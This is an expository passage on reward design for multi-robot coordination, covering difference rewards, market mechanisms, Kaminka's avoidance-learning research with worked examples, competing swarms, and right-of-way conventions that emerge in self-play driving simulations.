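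Requiring the rewards to add up to the group's total output would do harm. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman studied rewards that meet this requirement, depend only on local information and work for groups of any size. To guarantee an equilibrium in which no robot chooses at random, the designer has to calculate *Shapley values*, which average what a robot adds over every order in which the robots could arrive. The number of orders grows quickly, from 720 for six robots to more than two billion billion for twenty. Such rewards also cannot guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. For example, the Shapley values of identical robots in the aisle are equal shares of the aisle's output, so each robot gets what it delivers itself, and four of them crowd in.

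The best reward also depends on what the agents can observe. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) reports that for certain covering tasks, difference rewards are optimal when the agents are "blind", meaning they cannot see what others have chosen. It also considers the case where the designer must write the rewards before knowing which agents will be able to observe which others.

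### Robots that trade with one another

A market can also make robots' selfishness useful. In *A Free Market Architecture for Coordinating Multiple Robots*, Stentz and Dias (1999) proposed that robots on one team bid for tasks in an invented currency. Each robot earns revenue for completing tasks, pays for the resources it uses, such as time and fuel, and tries to maximize its profit.

Suppose a delivery pays 20 credits. It would cost robot A 12 credits in time and fuel, and robot B 7. B can offer to do it for less, so it wins the job. On the way, B finds its route blocked, and its remaining cost rises to 15. A has meanwhile come closer and could now finish the job for 11. If B pays A 13 to take over, each is 2 credits better off, and the team saves 4. The 13 credits don't change the team's total profit, because one robot's payment is the other's income. That total is the value of the completed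 work minus the real cost of doing it.

In a human market, a bidder might exaggerate their costs to get a better price. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers of artificial agents needn't worry about this because they set the agents' entire "psychology", and conclude that such systems don't need auctions to get agents to tell the truth. An auction may still be useful to a robot team because each robot knows its own position and battery level, and can summarize them in a bid, a single number that it can send by radio.

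A market works well only if its prices reflect the harm robots do to one another. If the aisle is free, robots that maximise profit will crowd it just as robots that maximise their own output do. The third robot to enter slows each of the two already there by 2 items an hour. A toll equal to this total loss of 4 items would leave it with 2 items in the aisle, compared with 3 on the detour, so it would take the detour. The second robot would still enter, since it would keep 4 of its 8 items. Wolpert and Tumer regard tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal, and a designer who controls the software can program the new goal directly.

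### When the best reward is not the designer's goal

In the bar experiment, the designer wanted a high total for the group, yet agents rewarded with that total learned much more slowly than agents given the difference reward. Perfect learners would not have had this difficulty. The difference reward helps because real learners have limited time and data.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a general question, known as the *optimal reward problem*. The designer has a goal *U*, an agent with certain abilities, and a set *R* of rewards that the agent could receive. The best reward is

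*r*\* = the *r* in *R* with the highest expected *U* when the agent tries to maximise *r*

The designer judges a reward only by the behaviour it produces. If *R*, the set of candidate rewards, includes the designer's own goal, the best reward in the set can't do worse than that goal, and it may do better if the agent is limited.

Suppose a robot can plan only three steps ahead and is holding an item five steps from the nest. If it is rewarded only for deliveries, every plan it can consider is worth zero, so it may wander off. If it also gets 0.1 for each step towards the nest and loses 0.1 for each step away, it will head for the nest. The designer rewards these steps only to get the item delivered, and a robot that could plan five steps ahead wouldn't need the extra reward.

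The simulated bird of Sorg, Singh and Lewis, described earlier, ate more than 8,000 times as many worms when rewarded mostly for novelty as when rewarded for eating. The novelty reward partly made up for the bird's inability to remember where it had already looked.

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to teams. Each agent learned its own reward while planning how to act. In two simple simulated tasks, these teams did better than teams in which every agent used the same given team reward, even after allowing for the extra computing. One reason was that agents with different rewards could specialise in different roles.

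A reward that compensates for a robot's weaknesses may hinder the robot once it improves. A bird with a good memory could plan its search without help, and a reward for novelty might distract it from eating. The designer would have to search for a new reward after each upgrade, and perhaps after each change to the floor.

### Whose goal it is

It may seem odd to call a robot self-interested when a designer wrote its reward to suit the group, and some theorists of autonomous agents would say that it has no interests of its own. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, holds that an autonomous agent has its own goals and adopts another's goal only when doing so serves one of them. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, distinguish agents, which may serve goals that others give them, from autonomous agents, which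 generate goals from their own motivations. By these standards, a delivery robot with a difference reward is a tool, because it never decided to help the team and has no prior interest that it could set aside.

The reply to this objection is that a robot's behaviour depends on the reward it maximises. The definition of a Nash equilibrium uses only actions and payoffs. Four robots that maximise their own output will crowd the aisle whether a programmer chose that reward, an owner insisted on it, or the robots somehow arrived at it themselves. This reply seems right for predicting a traffic jam. The objection is stronger as a warning about the term "self-interested", since an experiment with programmed rewards doesn't show that agents with interests of their own would agree to cooperate.

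Where a reward comes from matters when someone wants to change it. In the bar problem, the best outcome leaves 132 of the 168 agents on a night worth almost nothing. A single designer who cares only about the total has no reason to object. But if each agent had a separate owner, each owner might be paid an equal share of the value of their agent's night. An owner whose agent was in the crowd would then earn almost nothing, but could earn about 0.31 a week by moving the agent to one of the good nights. That owner would have a strong reason to replace the difference reward with the agent's own share. If all the owners did so, the agents would spread out evenly again, and the total would fall by more than three quarters.

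## Robots that learn which avoidance method to use, 2010 to 2025

A robot can calculate its difference reward only if it knows what the other robots are delivering. A small robot on a crowded floor usually doesn't know this, but it can measure time. Since about 2010, Gal Kaminka and his students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel have tried to turn the time a robot spends on avoidance into a reward that serves the whole group. Each robot uses the reward to learn which avoidance method works best for it. Kaminka thought this approach reasonable because the 2008 comparison of seven methods had found none that was best at every group size.

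### A reward that needs only a clock

The approach divides a robot's run into intervals. Each interval begins when the robot detects an impending collision. The robot picks an avoidance method, which steers it until the way is clear, and then works until the next collision. If *A* is the avoidance time in an interval and *P* is the work time, the robot's *effectiveness index* is

EI = *A* / (*A* + *P*)

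A robot that backs off for 5 seconds and then works for 15 has an index of 5/20, or 0.25, and lower is better. If another collision interrupts the avoiding move, Kaminka and Douchan count the whole interval as avoidance, so a method that steers the robot straight into another robot gets an index of 1, the worst possible.

Kaminka, Dan Erusalimchik and Sarit Kraus introduced the index in 2010. Their robots chose among complete avoidance methods, such as backing away for a fixed time, rather than among single movements, so each robot had to learn only a few numbers, one estimate per method.

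The robots learned with a step size as high as 0.8, so each reacted mainly to its last few collisions and rarely settled on one method. The early experiments included dog-shaped AIBO robots that collected cans. According to Kaminka and Douchan, groups that learned this way often did better than groups in which every robot used the same method or picked one at random.

However, the index does not measure how a robot's actions affect the others. Suppose three robots meet, and one of them can push or yield. The next collision comes 20 seconds later in either case.

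| | The robot pushes | The robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Its own avoidance time | 2 s | 5 s |
| Avoidance time of each of the other two | 12 s | 3 s |
| Its own work time | 18 s | 15 s |
| Work time of all three together | 34 s | 49 s |
| Its effectiveness index | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The robot will learn to push, which loses the group 15 seconds of work each time. Bar-Ilan University's web page about the research, *Rational Swarms*, compares this kind of failure to the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Yinon Douchan and Kaminka moved from foraging to a simulated warehouse, learning from the index did not always work. They then looked for a version with a firmer theoretical basis.

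### From avoidance time to deliveries

In 2019, Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka proved two theorems about avoidance time. The first connects it to collective utility. Suppose each second of work earns the group *g*, and each second on the floor, working or not, costs *c*, for example in battery power. If *n* robots run for a time *T*, their work time and avoidance time add up to *nT*. Let CO, the *coordination overhead*, be the total avoidance time of all the robots divided by *T*. Collective utility is then

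*U* = *nT*(*g* − *c*) − *gT* × CO

Every second the group saves on avoidance therefore earns it *g*, so minimising avoidance time is the same as maximising collective utility.

The published proof mistakenly gives the robots' total work time as *T*(1 − CO) instead of *T*(*n* − CO). Suppose three robots run for 60 minutes and each spends half the time on avoidance. CO is 90/60, or 1.5, and the robots work for a total of 60 × (3 − 1.5) = 90 minutes. With 1 in place of 3, the total would be −30 minutes. The theorem still holds because CO has the same coefficient in both versions. Kaminka and Douchan's later proof repeats the mistake, but *Swarming Bandits* (Hartman, 2022), a master's thesis from the same group, correctly adds up the time of all *n* robots.

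The other theorem is about which methods the robots should use. It applies when all the robots take part in every collision and the same combination of methods always produces the same avoidance and work times. CO is then an average of the sum of the robots' effectiveness indices, with longer intervals counting for more.

For example, suppose two robots can resolve a collision with either of two combinations of methods. The first leads to an interval of 20 seconds in which they spend 4 and 6 seconds on avoidance, so their indices add up to 0.5. The second leads to an interval of 10 seconds in which they spend 1 and 2 seconds, so the sum is 0.3. If they use each combination once, they spend 13 of 30 seconds on avoidance, and CO is 0.43. CO is an average of the sums, weighted by interval length, so it can't be lower than the lowest sum. The robots therefore do best by using the combination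 with the lowest sum after every collision.

The sum can rise while one robot's own index falls. In the three-robot example, the sum is (5 + 3 + 3)/20, or 0.55, when the robot yields and (2 + 12 + 12)/20, or 1.30, when it pushes.

### Charging a robot for the time it costs others

No robot can observe this sum, so Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka derived a difference reward from it, which is the sum of the indices with the robot minus the sum without it. They treated an absent robot as one that spends the entire interval on avoidance, with an index of 1, and assumed that its absence wouldn't change the length of the interval. The result is

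(*A* + *A*ₒ) / (*A* + *P*) − 1

where *A*ₒ is the extra avoidance time that the robot causes the others. The −1 doesn't affect which method scores best, so the robot can leave it out. Kaminka and Douchan call this the *aligned effectiveness index*. If the other two robots would have had no delay without the pushing robot, its aligned index is 1.30 for pushing and 0.55 for yielding, and it learns to yield.

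The robot can't measure *A*ₒ either. The researchers replaced it with the number of robots nearby multiplied by a guess at how long each was delayed. One guess is zero, which gives the original effectiveness index. Another is the robot's own avoidance time in the same collision. The other four use its past average avoidance time: over all collisions, over all methods, for its quickest method or for its slowest.

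In the three-robot example, every one of these guesses favours pushing. If the guess is the quickest method, each of the others counts as losing 2 seconds, whatever the robot does. Pushing then scores (2 + 4)/20, or 0.30, and yielding scores (5 + 4)/20, or 0.45. The robot's records do not include the 12 seconds that the others lost.

Such a guess can still be useful because it acts as a fixed penalty for each collision. The original index is 0.10 both for a method that spends 1 second on avoidance every 10 seconds and for one that spends 2 seconds every 20. With one robot nearby and a penalty of 1 second, the scores become 0.20 and 0.15, so the robot favors the method with less frequent collisions. This also helps the other robots, even though the robot never measures how much time they lost.

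### Tests in a simulated warehouse

The group ran many of its tests in Alphabet Soup, a warehouse simulator written by engineers at the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems. In the simulator, robots carry buckets of letters to stations that assemble words. Most runs lasted 10 minutes, and the score was the number of letters placed in the last 30 seconds.

In a 2016 study, Douchan and Kaminka tested groups of 10 to 40 robots, with 60 runs for each setting. Five groups each used one fixed method: Repel, Noise, Aggression, "best evade" (driving in the emptiest direction for a set time), or the simulator's own mixture of best evade and random movement. Robots in a sixth group picked a method at random in each collision, and those in a seventh learned from the effectiveness index. Repel, Noise and Aggression did worst. Learning and random choice were both among the four best, and Douchan and Kaminka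 caution that the differences among these four weren't necessarily statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the robots had learned anything useful.

The way the robots averaged their experience caused part of the difficulty. Suppose a robot spends 1 second on avoidance in an interval of 2 seconds, and then 1 second in an interval of 20. Its indices are 0.50 and 0.05, which average 0.275, although it spent only 2 of the 22 seconds, or 9%, on avoidance. Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka therefore modified the learning algorithm so that longer intervals count for more. The step size is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*) for an interval of *t* seconds. With *τ* set to 10 seconds, as in their experiments, the step size is 0.18 for an interval of 2 seconds and 0.86 for one of 20 seconds.

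The researchers tested this algorithm with the quickest-method guess and two sets of five avoidance methods. The two sets differed in how long some moves lasted. The learning robots did significantly better than both random choice and the simulator's own method with one set, but only slightly better with the other.

They also compared rewards based on time with rewards based on letters. The letter-based rewards were the whole group's rate of placing letters, the robot's own rate, an estimated difference reward, and an estimated aristocrat utility, which compares an action with the robot's average action. Over more than 100 runs of 8 minutes for each reward, the difference reward did best of these four, which agrees with what Wolpert and Tumer had found in other settings, but three learners that used time did better.

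Kaminka explains that time is a finer measure than the number of letters placed. If a robot places a letter every two minutes and has a collision every ten seconds, it places no letter in eleven out of twelve intervals between collisions. Counting letters in those intervals can't distinguish a good avoidance method from a bad one, whereas measuring time gives the robot a different number for each interval.

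Two of the three successful time-based learners used the original effectiveness index, which doesn't account for the other robots. In a later warehouse test with ordinary learning, the original index also beat every estimate of what the other robots lose. The quickest-method estimate performed best only with the modified algorithm. Kaminka writes that aligned rewards have produced superior results over the years, but these tests don't cleanly separate the benefit of alignment from that of a better learning algorithm.

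### Tests on a table

The physical tests used Krembots, cylindrical robots 6.5 centimetres across that can tell another robot from a fixed obstacle. They foraged on a 150 by 80 centimetre table with 11 stations. A robot that reached a station had to carry an imaginary item to a lit home area. The robots could not tell where they were, so they searched for stations at random. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers counted the items delivered in the last 15 minutes.

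The robots could use best evade for either 0.5 seconds or 10 seconds. Groups of four delivered most when every robot always used the short move. Robots that used ordinary learning from the effectiveness index delivered less, whether the step size was large or small. Robots that used the modified algorithm came very close to the best result and spent 95% of their time on the short move and the work that followed it. The other 5% is roughly what one would expect, because a robot must occasionally try the long move and each trial takes ten seconds.

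Groups of eight robots did best with a mixture of short and long moves. Robots that learned with a small step size came to divide their time about equally between the two, and they did better than robots with the large step size that had worked well in the warehouse.

Learning is more useful when the designer doesn't know how crowded the table will be. A designer who knew there would always be four robots could have programmed the short move directly.

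### Why identical robots learn different habits

In most of the group's experiments, physically identical robots with the same learning program came to prefer different avoidance methods. Kaminka reports that swarms rarely settled on a single method.

At a narrow doorway, one robot does best by going and the other by yielding. Small differences in the robots' early collisions may lead them to take different roles, and each then has a reason to keep its role.

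To test whether the variety itself helped, Kaminka and Douchan turned learning off and set the mixture by hand. Twenty warehouse robots used best evade for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. In one version, a fixed share of the robots always used the short move and the rest always used the long one. In the other, every robot chose at random in each collision, with the same odds. In both, the group placed the most letters when the short move's share was between about 30% and 50%, and the fewest when all the robots always used the same move.

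The version with random choices complicates the case for specialised robots, because all of its robots ran the same program with the same odds. Some of the benefit therefore comes from robots reacting differently in a given collision, which doesn't require them to have different habits. The test also compared the mixtures only with groups that used the shortest or the longest move. A group in which every robot evaded for, say, 300 milliseconds might have done as well.

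Robots that learned performed better than the hand-set mixtures. Those with a small step size, which settle into habits, beat the groups with fixed shares, and those with a large step size beat the groups that chose at random.

Tucker Balch had reached the opposite conclusion in 1999, when simulated groups of up to eight foraging robots seemed to do better if all the robots behaved alike. Kaminka and Douchan attribute the difference to communication, since Balch's robots could tell one another where items and the home area were. The results from the four Krembots suggest that small groups may not need variety even without communication.

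### Rewarding work time

Hartman replaced the effectiveness index with a reward based on work time and treated the choice of method as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each avoidance method, the robot divides its total work time in the intervals after using that method by the total length of those intervals, which avoids the problem of averaging ratios.

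The robot then adds a bonus to each estimate so that it keeps trying methods it has rarely used. The bonus is √(2 ln *N* / *m*), where *N* is the number of collisions so far and *m* is the number of times it has used the method. After 100 collisions, a method used 10 times gets a bonus of 0.96, and one used 90 times gets 0.32.

To account for other robots, Hartman assumed that without this robot the collision wouldn't have happened, and that each neighbour would have had twice as much work time. Since the robot can't see its neighbours' work time, it uses its own average for the same method. The reward for an interval is then

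*P* − *k* × (average *P* for this method)

where *k* is the number of neighbours, which the robot estimates by counting blocked sensors.

Under this formula, if the number of neighbours is unrelated to the method chosen, every method has an average reward of about zero with one neighbour. With two neighbours, the average is minus the work time, so the robot prefers the method that leaves it less time to work. In the three-robot example, pushing scores 18 − 36 = −18 and yielding scores 15 − 30 = −15. The robot correctly yields, but it would also choose a method that wasted its own time and helped no other robot.

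Hartman tested the robots in a physics simulation of Krembots, in groups of 5 to 30, and reported better results than earlier methods. It isn't clear from the formula why the robots did so well. One possibility is that when all the rewards are close to zero, the bonus makes a robot use every method about equally often, and random choice had been among the best policies in the warehouse.

### The 2025 model

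In 2025, Kaminka combined this line of work in a *team Markov game*, a series of smaller games in which all the players receive the same payoff. Each collision starts one of the smaller games, whose *state* is the type of collision, such as front to front or front to rear. The robots' choices determine how long each robot spends on avoidance and affect which type of collision comes next. The goal is to maximize the average payoff per unit of time.

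In the model, each second of work adds *β* to the group's payoff, and each second of avoidance subtracts *α*. If each robot spends *P* seconds on work and *C* seconds on avoidance in an interval, with *P* and *C* varying by robot, the group's payoff for that interval is the sum of *βP* − *αC* over all the robots.

To calculate a difference reward for robot *i*, Kaminka has to decide what would have happened without it. At one extreme, the robot is a "disruptor" that caused the whole conflict, and without it the others would have worked for the entire interval. At the other, it is a "benefactor", and without it the others would have stayed stuck for the entire interval. Kaminka says the paper takes the benefactor view, but it describes the disruptor case and uses that case's formula, which values each other robot's interval at *β*(*Pⱼ* + *Cⱼ*). Robot *i* contributes nothing when it is absent.

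Subtracting the payoff without the robot from the payoff with it gives

*Dᵢ* = *βPᵢ* − *αCᵢ* + Σ(*βPⱼ* − *αCⱼ*) − Σ*β*(*Pⱼ* + *Cⱼ*)
= *βPᵢ* − *αCᵢ* − (*α* + *β*) Σ*Cⱼ*

where the sums run over the other robots. Their work time cancels. What remains is the robot's own payoff minus a charge for every second that the others spend on avoidance.

With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, the robot in the three-robot example gets a reward of 18 − 24 = −6 for pushing and 15 − 6 = 9 for yielding. Each reward is 40 less than the group's work time, which is 34 seconds if the robot pushes and 49 if it yields, because the other two robots would have worked for 40 seconds between them if undisturbed. The reward is therefore aligned with collective utility. It stays aligned when the intervals differ in length, as long as the robot maximises its reward per second, because the group's payoff per second differs from the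 robot's reward per second by *β*(*n* − 1), which the robot can't change.

### A stand-in that favours pushing

The exact reward still includes the avoidance times of other robots. Kaminka replaces each of them with the robot's own mean avoidance time, *C̄ᵢ*, and counts only the robots within sensing range. If there are *n* robots in range, including the robot itself, the measurable reward is

*βPᵢ* − *αCᵢ* − (*n* − 1)(*α* + *β*)*C̄ᵢ*

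If the robot keeps a separate mean for each method, this stand-in reverses the result in the three-robot example. Pushing scores 18 − 2 × 2 = 14 and yielding scores 15 − 2 × 5 = 5. The stand-in puts the other robots' total delay at 4 seconds when the robot pushes, although they lost 12, and at 10 seconds when it yields, although they lost 6.

Using one mean for all past collisions doesn't change the choice. If that mean is 3.5 seconds, pushing scores 18 − 7 = 11 and yielding scores 15 − 7 = 8. The same amount is subtracted for both methods, so the robot compares only its own times.

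A robot's own delay is a good estimate of the other robots' delays if a collision delays everyone about equally. The estimate fails if one robot saves time by delaying the others, which is the case where a selfish robot needs correcting.

A robot that pushes today will have to wait for another pushing robot tomorrow, so one might hope that repeated encounters would solve the problem. Suppose each robot can choose to push or yield in a third of its collisions, and is one of the other two robots in the rest. If they all push, each robot's avoidance time averages (2 + 12 + 12)/3, or 8.7 seconds. If they all yield, the average falls to (5 + 3 + 3)/3, or 3.7 seconds, so every robot is better off.

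But a robot that learns by itself can't compare these two situations. If it alone switches from pushing to yielding, its average rises from 8.7 to 9.7 seconds, because the others still make it wait 12 seconds when they push. It learns that yielding is worse. Changing roles spreads the delays caused by pushing evenly among the robots, but doesn't give any of them a reason to stop pushing.

Repetition can help if a robot later suffers from the harm it caused. The robots it pushed aside may still be in the way, so it may soon run into them again. If pushing shortened the interval between conflicts from 20 to 7 seconds, the robot would spend 2 of every 7 seconds on avoidance, or 29%, compared with 25% for yielding. Yielding would then score better even on the original effectiveness index. Robots might also all start yielding at about the same time by chance, but the reward would not keep them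 from going back to pushing.

Kaminka acknowledges that using the robot's own mean has no formal basis, and that experiments comparing it with other estimates, such as the minimum or maximum, were largely inconclusive. To his knowledge, nobody has proved that robots learning separately from the difference reward, exact or approximate, will reach the equilibrium with the highest collective utility. He calls this perhaps the most urgent open question, though he adds that in experiments the robots seem to reach that equilibrium in a wide range of environments. Those experiments show that learning can beat the alternatives the researchers tried, but confirming that the robots reached the best equilibrium would require knowing what that equilibrium is.

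The model also assumes that every robot takes part in every collision, which can't happen in a large swarm. A robot that isn't involved can count as having an avoidance time of zero, which keeps the mathematics consistent. But a robot may delay others that are too far away for it to sense. At the nest entrance, for example, one robot that pushes in can hold up a queue that extends well beyond its sensor range.

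### Robots that kept busy without working

Even a perfectly aligned reward fails if time spent free of collisions doesn't produce deliveries. Kaminka's robots that learned to move about doing nothing useful, described earlier, are an example. In the model, their *β* was close to zero.

Hartman documents a similar failure in simulation, where robots learned to maximise their work time by moving in circles. A robot that circles in a quiet spot meets few others, so it spends little time on avoidance and earns a high reward, even though it brings nothing home.

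A designer could prevent this by rewarding work time only when it ends in a pickup or delivery, which the robot can detect on board. But these events are rare compared with collisions, so the robot would lose much of the detail that made time a better reward than letters in the warehouse. Kaminka recommends checking carefully that work time and useful output rise together.

The reward also counts every second of avoidance equally, even though one method may use much more energy than another that takes just as long. Kaminka suggests giving each method its own values of *α* and *β*, which the designer would have to know or measure.

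Physical robots may also mistake a wall for another robot. They then start a new interval and judge an avoidance method by a collision that involved no other robot. The Krembots could tell walls from robots, but Kaminka lists this confusion as a general difficulty with real robots. Another difficulty is that the number of estimates a robot has to learn grows quickly as it distinguishes more kinds of collision, so most of the experiments used one state or a few.

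### Learning to stay out of the way

Other researchers have looked for different signs that a robot is in others' way. In 2015, Julio Godoy and colleagues introduced ALAN, in which a robot learns which preferred velocity to give to ORCA, a method that has robots share the movement needed to avoid each other. ORCA then adjusts this velocity to prevent a collision.

Kaminka and Douchan describe ALAN's reward as a weighted sum of two numbers. The first is the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of its goal, which is 1 when the robot heads straight for the goal. The second, a "politeness" factor, is the cosine of the angle between the robot's preferred velocity and the one ORCA computes, which is 1 when ORCA doesn't change the robot's direction.

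Suppose the two numbers have equal weight and a crowd lies straight ahead. If the robot prefers to drive straight at its goal and ORCA turns it by 60 degrees, both cosines are 0.5, and so is the reward. If the robot instead prefers a direction 45 degrees to the side, and ORCA does not change its course, the cosines are 0.71 and 1 and the reward is 0.85, so the robot learns to go round the crowd. Unlike the effectiveness index, this reward penalises a robot for heading into others even if it gets through quickly.

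According to Kaminka and Douchan, ALAN does better than either ORCA or reinforcement learning alone. They point out that it can choose only among options within ORCA and has no performance guarantee. Like ORCA, it needs the positions and velocities of nearby robots, which a Krembot can't measure.

In 2022, Kehinde Aina and colleagues studied robots that carried pellets through a narrow tunnel and learned from collisions when to turn back. A robot that turns back gives up its trip but makes room for the others, much like yielding at the nest entrance. A tunnel is a good place to learn this from collisions, because a robot that drives into a jam gets stuck with the others.

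### Swarms that compete

All of these robots belonged to one team. *Competitive Multi-Swarm Systems* (Katz, 2023), another thesis from Kaminka's group, extended the model to two or more swarms that forage on the same floor, each trying to collect more than its rivals. A swarm's score is its total minus the combined total of the other swarms.

Competition between swarms changes which avoidance moves are good. Suppose a robot gives up 2 seconds of its own work to block a rival, which loses 8 seconds. The two swarms together lose 10 seconds, but the blocking robot's swarm improves its score relative to the rival swarm by 6. A difference reward would discourage this move within a single team, but a competing robot has an incentive to make it, because delaying a rival helps its side just as doing its own job does.

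Blocking is less attractive with three swarms. The blocking robot's swarm still improves its score by 6, but the third swarm's score rises by 10 because only its two rivals lose time.

Katz tested this with simulated robots whose light colour showed their team. One arena held two swarms of 25 robots each. When a robot met a rival, it could "fight" by driving towards it or "flee" by turning to the emptiest direction. Some swarms always fought or always fled, while others learned what to do from a time-based reward. The robots could also learn separately how to treat members of their own swarm.

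In games that ended after 50 pucks, a learning swarm always beat a swarm that attacked, and won or tied against one that avoided collisions. Katz also compared learning with and without a difference reward. The swarm with the difference reward always did at least as well as the one without it, against both attackers and avoiders.

In further tests, the learning swarm had slower robots (a speed of 60 against the rivals' 70), fewer robots (six for every seven of theirs), or a home farther from some of the pucks. Across the experiments, a learning swarm did at least as well as a swarm with a fixed policy, and usually better.

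Surprisingly, the swarms' combined total often rose when they competed. Fighting may sometimes have settled conflicts faster. Two robots that both try to avoid a collision may turn the same way and meet again, but if one drives on and the other turns away, they get past each other. A rule that one colour goes first could have the same effect without any robot trying to obstruct another.

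## Right-of-way habits that arise in training, 2017 to 2026

Kaminka's robots learned when to use each avoidance method, but a person had written the methods. A neural network can learn the moves themselves, and robots that learn this way sometimes develop habits that nobody programmed, such as passing on the right.

A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Here its inputs are what a robot senses, such as its neighbours' positions and speeds, and its output is usually a steering or speed command. The designer runs simulated encounters in which each robot gains reward for reaching its own goal and loses reward for colliding. Suppose robots in a certain position usually collect a total of 0.6 from then on. If one brakes there and collects 0.8, the training program adjusts the numbers to make braking slightly more likely. If another accelerates, crashes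 and ends up with −0.25, the program makes accelerating less likely.

In most of this work, every robot in the simulation runs the same network, so each robot practises against copies of itself. This is called *self-play*. A robot's partners improve as it does, and the designer doesn't have to model how other robots behave.

### A convention written into the reward

CADRL, which researchers at MIT published in 2017, was an early system of this kind. A robot received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and the reward shrank the longer the trip took. It lost 0.25 for a collision and a smaller amount for coming within 20 centimetres of another robot. CADRL's network estimated the reward a robot could expect from a given situation. The robot predicted where each of a set of possible velocities would lead and picked the one with the highest estimate.

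In simulation, the researchers reported that CADRL improved the time robots took to reach their goals by more than 26% over ORCA. ORCA computes the smallest correction that prevents a collision, while CADRL's estimates cover the rest of the trip, so a robot may make a larger turn early if that saves time later.

CADRL's reward favours neither side for passing. A successor published the same year added a penalty for passing, overtaking or crossing on the wrong side, and the designer decided which side was wrong. The researchers ran it on a robotic vehicle that drove at walking pace among pedestrians. As with the preference for the right in Sato and Law's route planner, a robot can override this traffic law by accepting a penalty.

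### How a side can emerge by itself

Robots can also settle on a side without such a penalty. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide aisle, and each earns 1 if they get past each other and 0 if they bump. They get past if both move to their own right or both to their own left.

If the network moves right with probability *p*, then moving right earns *p* on average and moving left earns 1 − *p*. At 0.5, neither is better. But if *p* rises to 0.52 by chance, moving right earns 0.52 and moving left earns 0.48. Training then makes moving right more likely, which raises its value further. The network ends up always moving right, or always moving left if *p* first fell below 0.5 instead.

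Copies of one network can learn this convention easily because both robots do the same thing. The narrow doorway is harder because the network also has to learn which difference between the robots determines which one goes first.

### Road rules without a rulebook

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, looked for right-of-way habits in simulated cars. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. It also received small penalties for jerky driving and for the distance it still had to go. Both cars in a collision received the same penalty, regardless of which one caused it.

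The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. To imitate poor visibility, the researchers deleted a random share of these measurements at every step. The cars read a traffic light as one of three numbers, without being told which number meant stop.

Pal and colleagues report seven habits:

| Habit | What the researchers measured | Result |
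|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | Which signal cars saw as they entered a crossing | Fewer violations with more cars and noisier sensors |
| Keeping to lanes | Distance from the middle of the road | With eight cars, two lanes on the right-hand side |
| Right of way | Whether the car that arrived first also left first | Yes, about 85% of the time |
| Signalling | Link between a car's heading and a one-bit message to the car behind | Stronger with noisier sensors |
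| Fast lanes | Position of faster and slower cars on a highway | Faster cars on the right |
| Following distance | Whether a car had room to slow to the speed of the car ahead | Yes, 98.45% of the time |
| Care at crosswalks | Distance from pedestrians | Mostly more than 6 metres |

The following distance a car needs is the square of the difference between its speed and that of the car ahead, divided by twice its maximum deceleration. A car closing in at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 100/10, or 10 metres. Human drivers in recorded traffic kept this distance 99.56% of the time, slightly more often than the simulated cars did.

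Crowding and poor sensors both encouraged the habits. A car alone at a crossing had no reason to obey the light. The group moved as if around a roundabout when there were few cars and formed lanes when there were more. A car with good sensors can also run a red light safely when it sees the crossing road is clear. When a quarter or half of its measurements are missing, it can't be sure, so the light becomes more useful. Lanes also became more distinct with this many measurements missing. With three quarters missing, the cars no longer learned well.

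Some of these results are partly due to the set-up. In the traffic-light experiment, the cars drove along fixed straight paths and controlled only their acceleration. After training, the researchers watched the cars and assigned red, yellow and green to the three numbers in the way that best fitted human driving. There are six possible assignments, so some agreement with human rules was likely. But this choice of colours can't explain why violations became rarer as traffic grew.

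The most revealing result is that the fast simulated cars used the right lane on the one-way highway, even though the cars kept to the right-hand side of a two-way road. Human drivers in countries that drive on the right would expect the opposite, because slower traffic there normally keeps right and faster cars pass on the left. Either arrangement keeps slow cars out of the way of fast ones.

### A billion kilometres of practice

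In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues tried self-play on a much larger scale at Apple. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map and ran 38,400 such worlds at once. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

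Each road user had its own reward, which rose when it reached its goals or stayed centred in its lane and fell when it collided, ran a red light or stop sign, or accelerated too sharply. The simulator drew the weight of each term at random for every road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each road user had access to its own weights but not to anyone else's.

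The reward covered lane-keeping and stopping at red lights, but the cars learned to merge without a specific reward for it. In one test, a blocked highway forced several lanes of cars into one. After 100 million steps of training, where one step is one moment for one road user, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions, but only the cars on the right got through. Merging appeared after about five billion steps, although cars in the leftmost lane still usually failed. After 100 billion steps, every car got through reliably.

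The trained drivers also adapted to what others did. A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic went if the oncoming car gave way, and otherwise yielded.

The reward had no term for letting another car in. A car may still have had reason to do so, because it couldn't tell whether its neighbour would try to avoid a crash. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give some evidence of this danger in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a similar but smaller system in which the cars' penalty weights for collisions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The other car's weight made little difference, so careful drivers could not fully protect themselves from careless ones.

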